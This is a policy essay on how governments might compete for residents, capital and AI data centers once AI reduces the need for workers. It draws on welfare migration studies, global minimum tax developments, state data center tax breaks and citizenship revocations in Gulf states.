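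Adema (2026), in a comment with the same title, argues that this elasticity is much too high. Agersnap and colleagues counted only immigrants aged 30 or over, to avoid the effects of a new rule on young spouses, and measured immigration by the yearly change in their number. A refugee who had arrived as a child therefore counted as a new immigrant on turning 30. When Adema counted arrivals and departures directly, the average shortfall after 2002 was 1,900 people a year instead of 3,900. Denmark had also made it harder to bring in relatives and abolished a form of protection that it had granted to more than half of asylum seekers in 2001. At the same time, fewer people were leaving Iraq and Afghanistan, two important sources of refugees for Denmark.

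Adema instead looked at what share of the emigrants from each country chose Denmark. After the 2002 cut, arrivals were about a third lower than these shares would predict, but they did not clearly rise when benefits went back up. Denmark received 6.6% of the Syrians who moved to a group of 12 European countries in 2011, and 2.9% in 2015, after more than three years of higher benefits. Over all three changes, the elasticity of arrivals was at most 0.28, too small to distinguish from zero. For asylum applications it was 0.77, though the 2015 refugee crisis makes that figure very uncertain. Adema's account is more convincing, because restoring benefits should have brought people back if benefits had been the main attraction.

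Studies of where immigrants choose to live within a country have found even less evidence that generous benefits attract them. *Do Immigrants Move to Welfare?* (Ferwerda, Marbach and Hangartner, 2024) used records of everyone who received social assistance in Switzerland between 2005 and 2015. It found little sign that immigrants moved to places that paid more, even though payments differ a great deal between Swiss localities and moving is easy. In 1996, the US Congress barred new legal immigrants from many federal benefits for their first five years in the country, and some states used their own money to replace those benefits. *New Immigrants' Location Choices* (Kaushal, 2005) found that the state benefits made little difference to where low-skilled, unmarried immigrant women settled.

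These studies disagree partly because they cover people in different positions. A refugee choosing between Denmark and Sweden has no home in either and little chance of a job at first, since only about 10% of refugees in Denmark were working after a year. Someone who lives in a Swiss town may have friends, a school for her children and some part-time work there, and would have to leave these behind to get a slightly higher payment elsewhere. Even refugees may not think much about benefits, since they cannot receive them until the government approves their asylum application, which can take years.

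### Do states cut benefits because their neighbors do?

Until 1996, American states set their own payments under the main federal program for poor families, so most tests of the race to the bottom use those payments. Peterson and Rom (1989) found that a state's poor population grew when its benefits were high, and that states cut benefits when poverty was high.

Berry, Fording and Hanson (2003), in *Reassessing the “Race to the Bottom” in State Welfare Policy*, reply that generous states may also have been prosperous, so poor people could have moved there for jobs. Using yearly data on 48 states from 1961 to 1990, they estimate that if a state's neighbors cut benefits by 10%, its poverty rate would rise by 0.05 percentage points the next year. If retail wages in the neighboring states fell by 10%, it would rise by 0.86 points. When they left out most measures of job opportunities, as Peterson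 and Rom had done, the estimated effect of benefits was more than three times as large.

States responded to each other's cuts, but only slightly. When its neighbors cut their monthly benefit by $1, a state cut its own by an average of 6 cents the next year and 21 cents over five years. When monthly retail wages within the state fell by $1, it cut benefits by 14 cents. Politicians apparently cared more about keeping benefits in line with low wages than about what other states were paying. If AI lowered wages for simple jobs, states could respond in the same way by cutting benefits for people with no job.

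Other studies have found stronger reactions. Figlio, Kolpin and Reid (1998), in *Asymmetric Policy Interaction among Subnational Governments*, estimate that states responded at least twice as much to their neighbors' cuts as to increases. They point out that this can happen even if nobody moves, as long as politicians believe that people will. Burns (2012), in *Was There a 'Race to the Bottom' After Welfare Reform?*, looked at what families actually received, which depends on many rules besides the official maximum benefit. Before the 1996 reform, a state responded to a 10% cut by its neighbors with a cut of about 8.5%, and afterwards with one of 9.3%. When Burns accounted for how slowly states change their policies, the neighbors' estimated influence shrank, and for the official maximum it almost disappeared.

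States may also hold benefits down by not raising them. *Inequality and Competition in State Redistributive Systems* (Choi and Neshkova, 2019) describes an argument by the political scientist Craig Volden that states wanted to raise benefits but hesitated to do so before their neighbors did. When prices rise, an unchanged benefit buys less, even though no politician has had to propose a cut. In Berry and colleagues' data, states reduced the dollar amount of the benefit in only 112 of 1,440 cases, but left it unchanged while prices rose in 625.

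Competition between states also depends on how governments share the cost of benefits. Choi and Neshkova found strong competition over cash benefits from 2005 to 2011, but less over Medicaid. They attribute the difference to how the federal government funds the two programs. It pays a share of every dollar a state spends on Medicaid, but since 1996 it has given each state a fixed sum for cash benefits, so the state pays the full cost of any increase. For this reason, Brueckner recommends that the federal government pay a share of each extra dollar a state spends.

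States seem to have kept benefits somewhat lower than they would have without neighbors, mostly because they feared that poor people would move in to collect them, which few did. Piven, in *The Race Among the States in Welfare Benefits*, thinks researchers have paid too much attention to the poor. A state has more reason to worry about losing businesses, because they can move money and goods more easily than poor people can move themselves.

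### Keeping newcomers off the rolls

Denmark did not cut benefits for Danes. A government that worries about attracting poor migrants can exclude them from benefits without cutting benefits for everyone else. Agersnap and colleagues report that Canada and Germany have also passed special rules for immigrants. They warn that these rules could start a race to the bottom between countries, because each refugee who avoids one country goes to another.

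Most American states used to treat people from other states similarly, making them wait a year for benefits. In 1966 Connecticut refused benefits to Vivian Thompson, a pregnant 19-year-old with a small child, because she had recently moved from Massachusetts. In *Shapiro v. Thompson* (1969), the Supreme Court ruled that these waiting periods violated the constitutional right to travel and that states could not try to keep poor people out. The Court added that a mother who considers benefits when she moves is no less deserving than one who considers schools.

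The ruling offered a good test of the race to the bottom, because states could no longer protect themselves by making newcomers wait for benefits. Berry and colleagues estimate that states lowered monthly benefits by about $16 when they dropped the waiting periods, compared with an average benefit of $660 for a family of four. The true effect may be smaller, because states also had to revise their benefit rules by a federal deadline in July 1969, and some cut benefits when they did so. States did not respond more strongly to their neighbors' benefits after the ruling than before it.

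California later tried a milder rule, which would have limited newcomers in their first year to the benefits their previous state would have paid. A family of three from Louisiana would have received $190 a month instead of $641. In *Saenz v. Roe* (1999), the Supreme Court struck this down too, although Congress had authorized such rules in 1996. The Court held that Americans may choose which state to live in, and that the state must then treat them like its other citizens. The two rulings did not end the five-year wait that Congress had imposed on immigrants.

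The European Union gives most of its protection to people who work. A Pole who takes a job in Germany generally has the same right to benefits as a German worker. A Pole who is neither working nor looking for work can usually count on equal treatment only after five years of legal residence, and must generally support herself until then. In 2014 the EU's highest court ruled that Germany could refuse a basic benefit to Elisabeta Dano, a Romanian mother in Leipzig who was not looking for a job. Citizens whose work is no longer needed would be in her position if they moved to another EU country and did not look for a job.

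### A payment funded by AI

If one country used taxes on AI to pay every resident $30,000 a year, it might attract far more people than past benefits have. The American evidence comes from a time when wages affected where poor people lived much more than benefits did. If hardly anyone could earn a wage, the payment might be the main economic difference between countries. The closest existing evidence is probably from refugees in Denmark, who had little prospect of work at first and seem to have responded to benefits more than other migrants did.

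A waiting period would also be harder on migrants who could not work. Without wages, they would need savings or help from relatives, so even a short wait could keep out the poorest people. It would do little to deter anyone with savings. Suppose the country pays $20,000 a year more than a 30-year-old would get at home, and she expects to live another 50 years. A one-year wait would cost her $20,000 out of a possible $1 million. The government could make people wait longer, but the more it paid, the more reason it would have to stop migrants from becoming residents or citizens at all.

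An American state could not close itself off in this way. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly share of its oil wealth since 1982. Its original plan would have paid adults more for each year they had lived there since statehood in 1959, but in *Zobel v. Williams* (1982) the Supreme Court ruled this unconstitutional. Alaska now pays all eligible residents the same amount, generally after they have lived there for a full calendar year. The 2025 payment was $1,000, which gives people little reason to move there. A state that wanted to pay $30,000 would have to expect many more newcomers, so it might choose a much smaller payment or ask the federal government to take over the program.

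A national government has more control over who joins. It could keep the payment high and admit almost nobody, much like a full town in Tiebout's model. The Gulf monarchies already give their citizens generous benefits and tightly restrict who can become a citizen. This is fairly reassuring for idle citizens of a generous country, because voters can keep outsiders away without cutting their own payments. Idle people elsewhere would gain little from that country's generosity. Their governments would have no reason to match it unless their own voters saw how people lived there and demanded the same.

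## Competing for capital and AI firms instead of residents

A country that kept migrants out might still struggle to pay its own citizens generously, because the AI companies it wanted to tax could move abroad. Governments compete much harder for companies and their investments than for most people. Citizens whose work is no longer needed would depend on the taxes these companies paid, so the competition could hurt them even if no government meant it to.

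### Why governments tax mobile capital too little

Tiebout imagined people moving between towns. *Pigou, Tiebout, Property Taxation, and the Underprovision of Local Public Goods* (Zodrow and Mieszkowski, 1986) keeps people in place and lets capital move instead. In the model, a country has many identical regions and a fixed amount of capital, which goes wherever it earns most after tax. A flat charge on every resident would drive no capital away, but the regions cannot raise enough from it, so they also tax capital. Each region sets its tax rate assuming that the others will not change theirs in response.

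Suppose each region has $1 billion of capital and taxes it at 2% a year, which raises $20 million. If one region raises its rate to 3% and a fifth of its capital leaves, it collects $24 million from the remaining $800 million. It gains $4 million for services, but its landowners lose about $9 million because their land is less productive with less capital. Even if residents value each dollar of services at $1.50, the extra services are worth only $6 million to them, which is less than the landowners lose, so the region stays at 2%.

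If every region raised its rate to 3% together, owners would gain nothing by moving their capital. Each region would collect an extra $10 million. Its residents would earn $10 million less on the capital they own but get services worth $15 million to them, so they would be $5 million better off. Even so, no region has a reason to raise its rate alone.

Residents in this model don't work, but live on equal shares of the country's capital and their region's land. The model therefore fits an economy run by machines quite well, except that real ownership would be very unequal. A resident who owned nothing would not mind if land rents fell, and would want a higher tax as long as it raised more money. But even if people like her won every election, competition would limit what she received. If capital kept leaving at the same pace, revenue in her region would peak at $24.5 million, at a tax rate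 of 3.5%. If all the regions set that rate together, each could collect $35 million.

Assuming that the amount of capital is fixed makes taxing it look easier than it is, because people may save and invest less if every government taxes capital heavily. Dorrell describes a study of British households in which researchers at the International Monetary Fund found that a 15% tax on capital income would reduce total household income by more than twice the revenue it raised.

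### Lower rates, higher revenue

The average corporate tax rate worldwide fell from 40% in 1980 to about 24% in 2025, according to the Tax Foundation, an American research group that generally favors lower taxes. The fall has stopped in recent years. Across a somewhat different set of countries, the OECD's *Corporate Tax Statistics 2026* (2026) puts the average at 28.0% in 2000, 21.5% in 2019 and 21.2% in 2026.

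Competition seems to explain much of the earlier fall in corporate tax rates. Devereux, Lockwood and Redoano (2008), in *Do countries compete over corporate tax rates?*, studied 21 countries between 1982 and 1999 and found that governments responded to each other's tax rates only if they let money cross their borders freely. Devereux and colleagues attribute almost all of the fall their model predicts to the removal of capital controls. Results vary a good deal across other studies, but Heimberger (2021), in *Corporate tax competition*, combined 604 estimates from 33 of them and found evidence of competition overall.

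Yet corporate tax rose from 12.3% of all tax revenue in 2000 (Il Sole 24 Ore, *Tax revenue*) to 17.3% in 2023. One reason is that governments removed many deductions and exemptions when they cut rates. *Capital Taxation, Development, and Globalization* (Bachas, Fisher-Post and colleagues, 2024) found another reason in developing countries. Trade moved business from small, informal firms into large companies, which are easier to tax, and the share of capital income that governments collected has risen since 1990. In rich countries that share fell between 1965 and 2018.

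So competition lowered tax rates without leaving governments short of revenue, at least while they could also tax wages. A government that lost most of its wage tax revenue would need far more from capital than any rich country collects now. In the United States, taxes add about 25% to an employer's cost of labor but only 5% to the cost of software and equipment, according to an estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu that Dorrell cites.

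### An agreement not to compete

In 2021 more than 135 countries agreed on a minimum tax of 15% for multinational companies with annual revenue above €750 million. Suppose such a company makes a profit of €100 million in a country that taxes it at 5%. That country can collect the missing €10 million itself. If it doesn't, the country where the parent company is based can, and if that country doesn't either, other countries where the company operates can. A country therefore gains little by offering a rate below 15%, because another government will collect the difference.

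The public stood to gain from this agreement because governments were colluding against companies, although collusion among rivals usually hurts people with little leverage. As in Zodrow and Mieszkowski's model, the agreement works best if every government joins. In January 2025 Donald Trump withdrew the United States from it, where most of the leading AI companies are based, and his administration threatened to retaliate against countries that applied the tax to American firms.

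The two sides reached a compromise a year later. Under the "side-by-side" arrangement, groups with an American parent are exempt from the two rules that let other countries tax profits made elsewhere, according to EY's *OECD releases 'side-by-side' arrangement exempting US multinationals* (2026). The exemption applies to financial years starting in 2026 or later. The official justification is that the United States has its own minimum taxes. Grant Thornton notes that American companies must still pay the top-up taxes that countries charge on profits made within their borders.

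For example, Bermuda can still collect 15% from an American AI company that books its profits there. If the company books them in the Cayman Islands, which had no such tax in 2025, the agreement no longer lets other countries collect the difference, and only American rules apply. Zorka Milin, a campaigner for corporate transparency, is quoted in the International Bar Association's *Unpicking Pillar Two* as saying that the agreement "simultaneously waters down and preserves the global minimum tax." The participating countries will review it in 2029.

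To measure the tax's effects in 2024, its first year, the OECD compared companies just above and just below the €750 million threshold. Those above it paid higher rates, but there was little sign of the cuts in investment and employment that critics had feared. Revenue rose by an estimated 2.4–3.4% of the world's corporate tax receipts, less than supporters had expected. The Cato Institute's *Global Minimum Tax Shortfall Undercuts OECD’s Own Selling Points* points out that the OECD had projected 6.5–8.1%.

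The OECD (2026) now expects a long-run gain of 3.2–5.4% in annual corporate tax revenue. If corporate taxes make up about 17% of all tax revenue, that gain would raise the total by less than 1%, which would replace little of the revenue from wage taxes.

Much of the money also goes to places where companies book their profits rather than where their customers live. The Irish Times' *OECD ‘top-up’ corporate tax to deliver €5bn boost to exchequer next year* (2026) reports that Ireland expects €5 billion from the tax next year. *Do Tax Havens Win Under Pillar 2?* (Speck, 2026) cites reports of windfalls in Guernsey, Jersey and Bermuda. Guernsey's treasury lead said fewer than 10% of multinationals there were leaving because of the higher tax, which suggests companies are less ready to move than governments have assumed. But one director-level tax expert Speck quotes thinks many are waiting to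 see how the rules develop.

Governments have found other ways to compete. The agreement allows some tax credits that a government pays in cash if a company owes too little tax to use them. It also covers only taxes on profits, so a government can still exempt a company from sales tax, as most American states do for data centers.

### What states give up for data centers

Data centers need many expensive computers and replace them often, so an exemption from sales tax can save their owners a lot of money. Texas expected its exemption to cost $130 million in 2025, but it cost more than $1 billion. Virginia's cost $1.6 billion that year, about 16 times the early projections, according to Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Won Billions in Tax Breaks. Some States Are Balking*. AutoInformed's *Data Center Tax Abatements Threaten State Budgets and You* reports that Georgia raised its forecast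 for 2026 to $2.5 billion. The national total is uncertain because at least 14 states do not disclose how much revenue they lose, according to a count by the campaign group Good Jobs First cited in Fortune (2026).

The states get few permanent jobs in return. Virginia's legislative auditors estimated in 2024 that a typical data center in the state employs about 50 people once it is running, though construction can employ 1,500 at its peak. To qualify for Virginia's exemption, a company must generally invest at least $150 million and create 50 well-paid jobs. Maryland requires only five jobs, according to News From The States. Virginia's exemption saves companies an average of about 4.8% of the price of equipment, so a company with $1 billion of computers and 50 workers at a site would save about $48 million, or nearly $1 million per job.

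Politicians often object to tax exemptions for data centers because they bring so few jobs. For someone who could not get a job anyway, the lost tax revenue matters more. A data center already produces a great deal with very few workers, as the whole economy might one day. Most residents could share in its earnings mainly through taxes, and many states have exempted data centers from one of those taxes.

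Supporters of exempting data center equipment from sales tax reply that sales taxes are supposed to work this way. National Taxpayers Union's *Sound Policies Not Subsidies* (2026) argues that states almost always exempt business equipment and that data centers get no special favor. If a state taxed both the computer and the service it provides, customers would in effect pay the tax twice. That is a fair point, but many states also don't tax online services, so they may collect little from either the equipment or the service.

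It is also hard to know how much investment the exemptions attract. Virginia's auditors estimated in 2019 that about 90% of the exempted investment would not have come to the state without the exemption. Bloomberg Government's *Backlash Spurs Review of Data Center Tax Breaks* (2026) reports that opponents cite signs that many data centers would be built anyway. Both could be right, since a company that needs a data center somewhere may choose the state that taxes it least. Virginia would then have a good reason to keep its exemption, even though the states together would collect more if they all dropped theirs.

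### What local opposition won

In 2026, lawmakers in 28 of the 38 states with data center tax incentives considered reducing or ending them, according to Georgia CEO's *Bloomberg Tax Report Examines Growing Debate Over State Data Center Tax Incentives* (2026). Maine repealed its exemption, and Ohio, Illinois and Arizona suspended theirs (Greenberg Traurig's *Virginia Legislature Approves Tax on Data Center Electricity Consumption*). The governors of Washington and Alabama signed smaller cuts to their states' incentives. Ohio's governor acted after learning that the state had lost $1.6 billion, not the $136 million it had projected (TechRadar's *A torrent of states are repealing data center tax exemptions*).

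Tight budgets were one reason, and voter opposition was another. In a Gallup poll cited in Kiplinger's *Virginia Approves First-of-Its-Kind Data Center Power Consumption Tax*, 71% of Americans opposed building AI data centers in their area. They worried about electricity bills, water and noise, which can concern people whether or not they have a job.

Virginia's legislature ended its regular session without a budget because members could not agree on the exemption. The final budget, passed in June, kept the exemption and added a two-year tax of 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour on the electricity data centers use. A site drawing 100 megawatts around the clock would pay about $9.6 million a year, a fifth of what it would save on each $1 billion of new computers. TaxProf Blog's *Virginia Rewrites the Tax Bargain for AI Data Centers* (2026) calls the deal "essentially what industry lobbyists asked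 for." The tax gave residents something, but far less than repealing the exemption would have.

Attempts to stop construction have had mixed results. Maine's legislature passed a temporary limit on large data centers, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it and set up an advisory council instead, according to Venable's *Data Center Tax Incentives Under Pressure as States Reassess Costs* (2026). In August 2025 the city council of Tucson, Arizona, unanimously rejected a large data center project after residents objected to its water use. The developer then pursued it outside the city with a design that needed much less water. In January 2026 Microsoft promised not to ask towns for lower property taxes and to pay enough for power that its data centers would not raise other customers' bills.

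These concessions are modest, but they confirm that the need for local permission gives people some leverage whether or not they work.

### Bids by whole countries

National governments are bidding as well. In February 2025 the European Commission announced a €20 billion fund for AI "gigafactories," computing centers with around 100,000 advanced chips each, and it has since enlarged the plan. That May the United Arab Emirates announced an AI campus in Abu Dhabi that could eventually use 5 gigawatts of power, about as much as five large nuclear reactors produce. Saudi Arabia launched a state-owned AI company, Humain, the same month.

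These governments want, in part, to avoid depending on foreign AI. Independence could help idle citizens, since a foreign supplier could threaten to cut off a country that taxed it heavily. But the bids are aimed at chipmakers, AI companies and the American officials who control chip exports. In a deal that did not involve its residents, the UAE promised to finance data centers in the United States at least as large as its own in exchange for chips.

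### Taxing what cannot leave

A company can choose among many places before it builds a data center, but it can't move the building or the power lines afterwards. Suppose a finished center earns $100 million a year more than it costs to run. Its owner will keep it open under any annual tax below $100 million, even if the owner wouldn't have built it expecting a tax of more than $20 million. Some states have considered taking advantage of this by ending a tax exemption for replacement equipment while keeping it for new projects.

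Companies know that governments may do this, so they ask for long-term promises. Virginia's exemption runs until at least 2035. Foreign investors may also be able to enforce such promises under a treaty, as Próspera is trying to do in Honduras. The most valuable part of a data center is its chips, which last only a few years, so an owner who dislikes a new tax can install the next set somewhere else. A government therefore has an advantage over companies that have already built, but only until they next have to invest.

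A more lasting approach is to tax what companies sell to a country's residents, wherever the companies' computers are. Customers cannot easily move abroad to avoid a sales tax, and a company that refuses to pay loses the market. This is probably the best answer to the fear that AI companies will escape taxation altogether. But the approach has political limits, as when Canada dropped a tax on digital services in June 2025 after Trump broke off trade talks over it.

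A tax on sales also works less well if the customers have no income of their own. If a government pays someone $10,000 and collects a 20% tax when she spends it, it is mostly taking back its own money. It gains only if sellers absorb some of the tax by lowering their prices, or if people who live on profits also pay it. So the revenue to support idle citizens would have to come largely from sales to the owners of AI, who can afford to live elsewhere.

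### Why owners who can leave may accept democracy

The political scientist Carles Boix (2021) argues in *AI and the Economic and Informational Foundations of Democracy* that mobile capital can help democracy, because rich people accept elections more readily when voters cannot take much from them. A landowner has reason to fear a majority that wants to divide his land, since he cannot move it abroad, while someone whose wealth consists of software can move it if taxes rise. Boix expects AI to make wealth more mobile, which should reduce the elite's resistance to democracy.

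Suppose the owners of AI have an income of 100, and ending democracy would cost them 30. If they cannot leave, voters might take 60, so the owners would gain by ending elections. If they can leave, voters can take only 20, which is less than a coup would cost. The political scientists John Freeman and Dennis Quinn found some support for this in 2012, reporting that unequal dictatorships were more likely to become democracies if they were open to international finance.

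But in this example citizens keep their votes because they can't gain very much by voting. They receive 20, and could receive almost 30 before a coup became worthwhile. A modest agreement between governments to tax mobile wealth could therefore help idle citizens without endangering democracy, but a very ambitious one might provoke the owners into a coup.

Boix also expects AI to increase inequality, which gives the rich more to lose from elections. He still thinks rich democracies will probably survive, partly because no democracy with an income per head above $10,000 broke down between 1800 and 2007. But all those countries needed their workers, so their survival is weaker evidence about countries that no longer do. Boix also thinks AI companies with few employees may resist public spending of little use to them, and their owners could use campaign donations to get their way. In 2012 the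 richest 0.01% of American households gave 40% of the money in federal campaigns, up from 10–15% until the early 1990s.

### What residents without jobs or shares could gain

Loudoun County, Virginia, shows what competition for AI investment can offer at best. It has the world's largest concentration of data centers, and it taxes the computers inside them every year as property. In recent years data centers have supplied nearly 40% of the county's general revenue, which has helped it pay for schools while lowering the tax rate on homes. Residents benefit from those schools even if they have no job and own no shares in an AI company.

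The county can charge this much because companies want to be near its unusually dense network connections and near each other. A place with nothing scarce to offer would have to compete by charging less. Even in Loudoun, residents share in the money because they elect the officials who set the tax and decide how to spend it. An unelected government could attract as many data centers and keep the proceeds.

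Boix suggests giving everyone some capital at birth, perhaps paid for by a tax on robots. Recipients could spend the returns as adults but could not sell the capital. They would gain from investment even if it went abroad, so they would no longer depend on their own government winning the competition for AI companies. They would still need their government to protect their property.

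## Citizens and noncitizen majorities in the Gulf states

Unlike Loudoun County, the monarchies of the Persian Gulf give their citizens little say over who governs. They still share their oil and gas income with these citizens, whose work private employers hardly use. This makes them the closest existing parallel to a state that gets its income from AI and still supports its people. But most residents of the richest Gulf monarchies are not citizens, and they get much less support.

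Kuwait had 5.31 million residents in June 2026, of whom 1.56 million, or about 30%, were citizens, according to Madhyamam's *Indians remain Kuwait’s largest expatriate community as population reaches 5.31 million*. Qatar and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) are less open about how many of their residents are citizens. GLMM's *GCC*, a table of official statistics, lists total populations of 3.14 million for Qatar and 11.29 million for the UAE in mid-2024, but has no count of citizens for either. Outside estimates usually put citizens at roughly a tenth of the population in both.

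Foreigners hold 96.4% of private-sector jobs in Kuwait, while the government employs four out of five Kuwaitis in the workforce (GPA's *Public-private employment divide persists*, 2026). Kuwaitis pay no income tax and get free schooling and health care. The UAE's ambassador to India told Shamani in *Inside Dubai* that Emiratis get help with wedding costs and with buying land.

Rulers still need these citizens for some work. A government whose population is mostly foreign needs people it trusts in its ministries, police and army, and all three countries introduced or revived conscription for male citizens between 2014 and 2017. Fear of unrest probably matters too. In 2011, as uprisings spread through the Arab world, Kuwait gave every citizen 1,000 dinars (about $3,600) and Qatar raised civil servants' basic pay by 60%.

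### Who counts as a citizen

Citizenship in the Gulf passes mainly from father to child. Saaed (2026), in *Deprivation of nationality in the Gulf*, reports that no Gulf state lets women pass it on on the same terms as men. Ahmed, whom Saaed interviewed, grew up in Bahrain with a Bahraini mother and a Pakistani father. When a company canceled his job contract, he had one month to find other work, return to school or leave the only country he had ever lived in.

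Naturalization is rare. Since 2021 UAE officials have been able to nominate investors, scientists, doctors and artists for citizenship, but nobody can apply. Kuwait ended naturalization altogether in July 2026, according to ADHRB's *Kuwait’s citizenship law overhaul amid mass revocations and growing human rights concerns* (2026).

Some families, known as Bidoon (from the Arabic for "without"), have lived in the Gulf for generations without any nationality. In Kuwait, many descend from people who did not apply for citizenship or lacked the right papers at independence in 1961. Others descend from men whom Kuwait recruited into its army and police in the 1960s (GLMM's *Kuwait population by nationality*). These men's families remained stateless even though the state needed the men as soldiers.

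The political scientist Noora Lori explains in *Offshore Citizens* (2019) how the UAE keeps people waiting for a decision about citizenship instead of accepting or expelling them. Lori traces some of these cases to the federation's beginnings in 1971, when its member emirates disagreed about whom to accept. From 2008 the UAE bought passports from the Comoros, a poor island country off East Africa, for stateless people living in the UAE. The passports gave no right to live in the Comoros, but they turned people who might have claimed Emirati citizenship into foreigners who needed a residence permit. In 2012 the UAE deported to Thailand one activist who held such a passport.

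Most migrants come under the kafala, or sponsorship, system, which ties their right to stay to an employer. UN Geneva's *Experts of the Committee on the Elimination of Racial Discrimination* (2026) describes the system in Kuwait, where migrants make up about 85% of the labor force. They cannot change jobs without their employer's initial approval, and since July 2025 private-sector migrant workers have also needed their employer's permission to leave the country. A UN expert cited reports that Kuwait deported around 40,000 migrants in 2025. Kuwait's delegation replied that it used administrative deportation only in grave cases.

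Migrants do nearly all the private sector's work in the Gulf states, yet governments there treat them much worse than citizens, who do very little of it. The economy would stop without migrants as a group, but an employer can replace almost any one of them from abroad, and the government can deport those who organize. Citizenship has therefore protected people there better than economic usefulness has. That is encouraging for citizens whose work is no longer needed, provided they keep their citizenship.

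### Kuwait takes citizenship back

Kuwait's elected parliament, the National Assembly, must confirm the crown prince, so princes who wanted to rule needed allies there. In the 1960s and 1970s one of them, Jaber al-Ali al-Sabah, registered large numbers of Bedouins as "citizens by origin," a status with full political rights that was meant for families settled in Kuwait before 1920. The Bedouin share of voters rose from 21% in 1963 to 45% in 1975, according to New Lines Magazine's *Kuwait Is Stripping Its People of Citizenship at an Unprecedented Rate*. Here a faction brought in outsiders for their votes, not their work. Jaber al-Ali never became crown prince, but the Bedouins he had registered kept their new status.

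Competition for standing abroad also helped. Kuwait had good reason to care what foreigners thought, because foreign armies had liberated it after Iraq invaded in 1990. After the invasion, members of the ruling family concluded that letting more Kuwaitis take part in politics would improve the country's international reputation and give it democratic legitimacy in another crisis. Parliament gave full political rights to naturalized citizens' children in 1994 and to women in 2005.

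The present emir, Mishal al-Ahmad al-Sabah, came to power in December 2023 and has undone much of this. His government began revoking citizenships in March 2024. In May he dissolved parliament and suspended parts of the constitution. The number of revocations grew rapidly from October, and by April 15, 2026, an independent group that tracks the official gazette had counted 71,059.

Kuwait's revocations have continued since. Arab Times' *Kuwait Issues 6 Decrees Revoking Citizenship from 1,266, Including Dependents* (2026) covers a batch in late April, and The National's *Kuwait revokes citizenship of more than 2000 people in latest crackdown* (2026) reports another 2,192 in June. October's batch of 415 included a billionaire, according to The National's *Kuwait revokes citizenship of 415 people in latest crackdown* (2026). Another 33 people lost their citizenship on December 6 (Arab Times'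 *Kuwait Revokes Citizenship of 33 Individuals*, 2026). These batches bring the total to about 75,000.

Many spouses, children and grandchildren hold citizenship through someone on the lists. An unnamed Kuwaiti academic told New Lines Magazine that 250,000 to 300,000 people might be affected in all, or nearly one citizen in five. The official count of citizens has fallen far less, from about 1.57 million at the end of 2024 to 1.56 million in June 2026. Either the estimate is too high or the count still includes many people who have lost their rights.

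When Kuwaiti officials revoke people's citizenship, they mostly accuse them of forging documents or secretly holding a second nationality. They can also revoke it for behavior that they think undermines Kuwait's social, economic or political situation. But New Lines Magazine found that most of those affected had become citizens legally. Many were foreign women who had given up another nationality after marrying Kuwaiti men. An estimated 31,703 of these women lost their citizenship in two months, beginning in December 2024. Other people affected had received citizenship for exceptional service to the country, or had Kuwaiti mothers and foreign fathers. A decree published in April 2026 classified nationality decisions as sovereign acts, which courts cannot review (bne IntelliNews' *Kuwait citizenship purge tops 50,000 as new decree tightens revocation rules*, 2026).

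The effects on people who relied on the state can be severe. One mother of a child with special needs lived on a state allowance and feared she would be unable to pay her rent. Benswait's *A Crisis of Statelessness* describes women whose employers demoted them or moved them to casual contracts, and whose pension payments were disrupted. The interior minister said that women who had become citizens through marriage could have their privileges back only if their "security file is clean." After Salwa al-Sayed criticized the policy online in March 2025, the government deported her to Egypt within days, separating her from her daughters. Kulveit and colleagues expect a state to gain this kind of power over citizens who live on its payments.

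Saving money may be one motive. If a government spent $60 billion a year on 1.5 million citizens, each would get $40,000. Removing 75,000 of them would save $3 billion, or raise everyone else's share to about $42,100. In Middle East Eye's *Kuwait citizenship crackdown leaves widows stateless and critics in exile*, a researcher at the rights group Salam said the revocations were partly a way to keep welfare affordable. But the government offered to restore many of the women's benefits, which it probably wouldn't have done if its main aim were to save money. The emir's speeches about returning Kuwait to its "native people" and the inclusion of critics among those who lost citizenship suggest that nativism and control were at least as important.

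In 2026 Kuwait also barred naturalized citizens and their descendants from voting or standing for office, according to GCHR's *Kuwait* (2026). Kuwait currently has no parliament to elect, but the ban means that descendants of people whose votes princes once courted could lose the vote even if they keep their citizenship.

### Qatar's World Cup

Qatar is a better-known test of whether a wish for prestige makes rulers treat people well. In 2010 FIFA, the governing body of world soccer, chose it to host the 2022 men's World Cup. For the next twelve years, unions and human rights groups could interest foreign journalists in how Qatar treated the migrants building its stadiums. In 2014 worker delegates filed a complaint with the International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN's labor agency. The ILO closed the case in 2017, after Qatar agreed to a program of reforms.

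Between 2018 and 2020, Qatar stopped requiring most migrants to get their employer's permission to leave the country. From 2020 they could also change jobs without permission, and in 2021 Qatar introduced a minimum wage of 1,000 riyals a month (about $275) and banned outdoor work for more of the summer. The ILO reported in 2022 that the minimum wage had raised basic pay for 280,000 people and that the government had approved about 350,000 job changes. Rivalry between states probably helped. Saudi Arabia, the UAE and others had begun an embargo of Qatar in June 2017, so it needed Western support more than usual.

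Qatar kept the main laws after the tournament, but a year later Amnesty International found that progress had largely stalled. Some employers still stopped workers from leaving by canceling their permits or falsely reporting them as runaways. Amnesty and other groups had asked FIFA to set aside at least $440 million for workers who had suffered abuse. In 2024 FIFA announced a $50 million legacy fund for other purposes.

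Still, migrants in Qatar have gained more than those in Kuwait, which had no tournament to protect and in 2025 introduced the kind of exit permission that Qatar had largely abolished. But the people who gained in Qatar were workers it could not do without, and its economy benefits when they can move to more productive jobs. The reforms don't show that a country trying to impress foreigners would spend money on people it doesn't need.

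Bahrain is more relevant to people who depend on their citizenship. It stripped more than 1,000 people of their nationality between 2012 and 2020, many of them political opponents. In 2019, after pressure from human rights groups and UN bodies, the king restored it to 551 of them, though Saaed cites an estimate that about 435 cases remain unresolved. Pressure has achieved little in Kuwait. The government set up a committee to hear complaints before a UN expert's visit in 2025, and GCHR reports that the UN's committee on racial discrimination has since urged it to stop revoking citizenship without proper assessment and transparent procedures. Kuwait still revoked more people's citizenship after that.

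### Golden visas

The Gulf states compete for some residents. Since 2019 the UAE has offered "golden visas," which now last ten years and can be renewed. Foreigners can qualify by owning property worth at least 2 million dirhams (about $545,000) or, if they are skilled employees, by earning a basic salary of at least 30,000 dirhams a month (about $8,200). Scientists, doctors and outstanding students can also qualify. Dubai issued about 158,000 of these visas in 2023, twice as many as in 2022. Saudi Arabia, Qatar and Bahrain have their own long-term permits, much like the investor visas that other countries sell.

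The UAE's golden visa frees its holder from the kafala sponsorship system because it does not depend on an employer. The UAE has therefore relaxed kafala most for people who could easily live elsewhere, while a construction worker still needs a sponsor. The golden visa does not grant citizenship, and its holder must meet the conditions again to renew it. An engineer who qualified by her salary might be unable to renew if AI had taken over her job.

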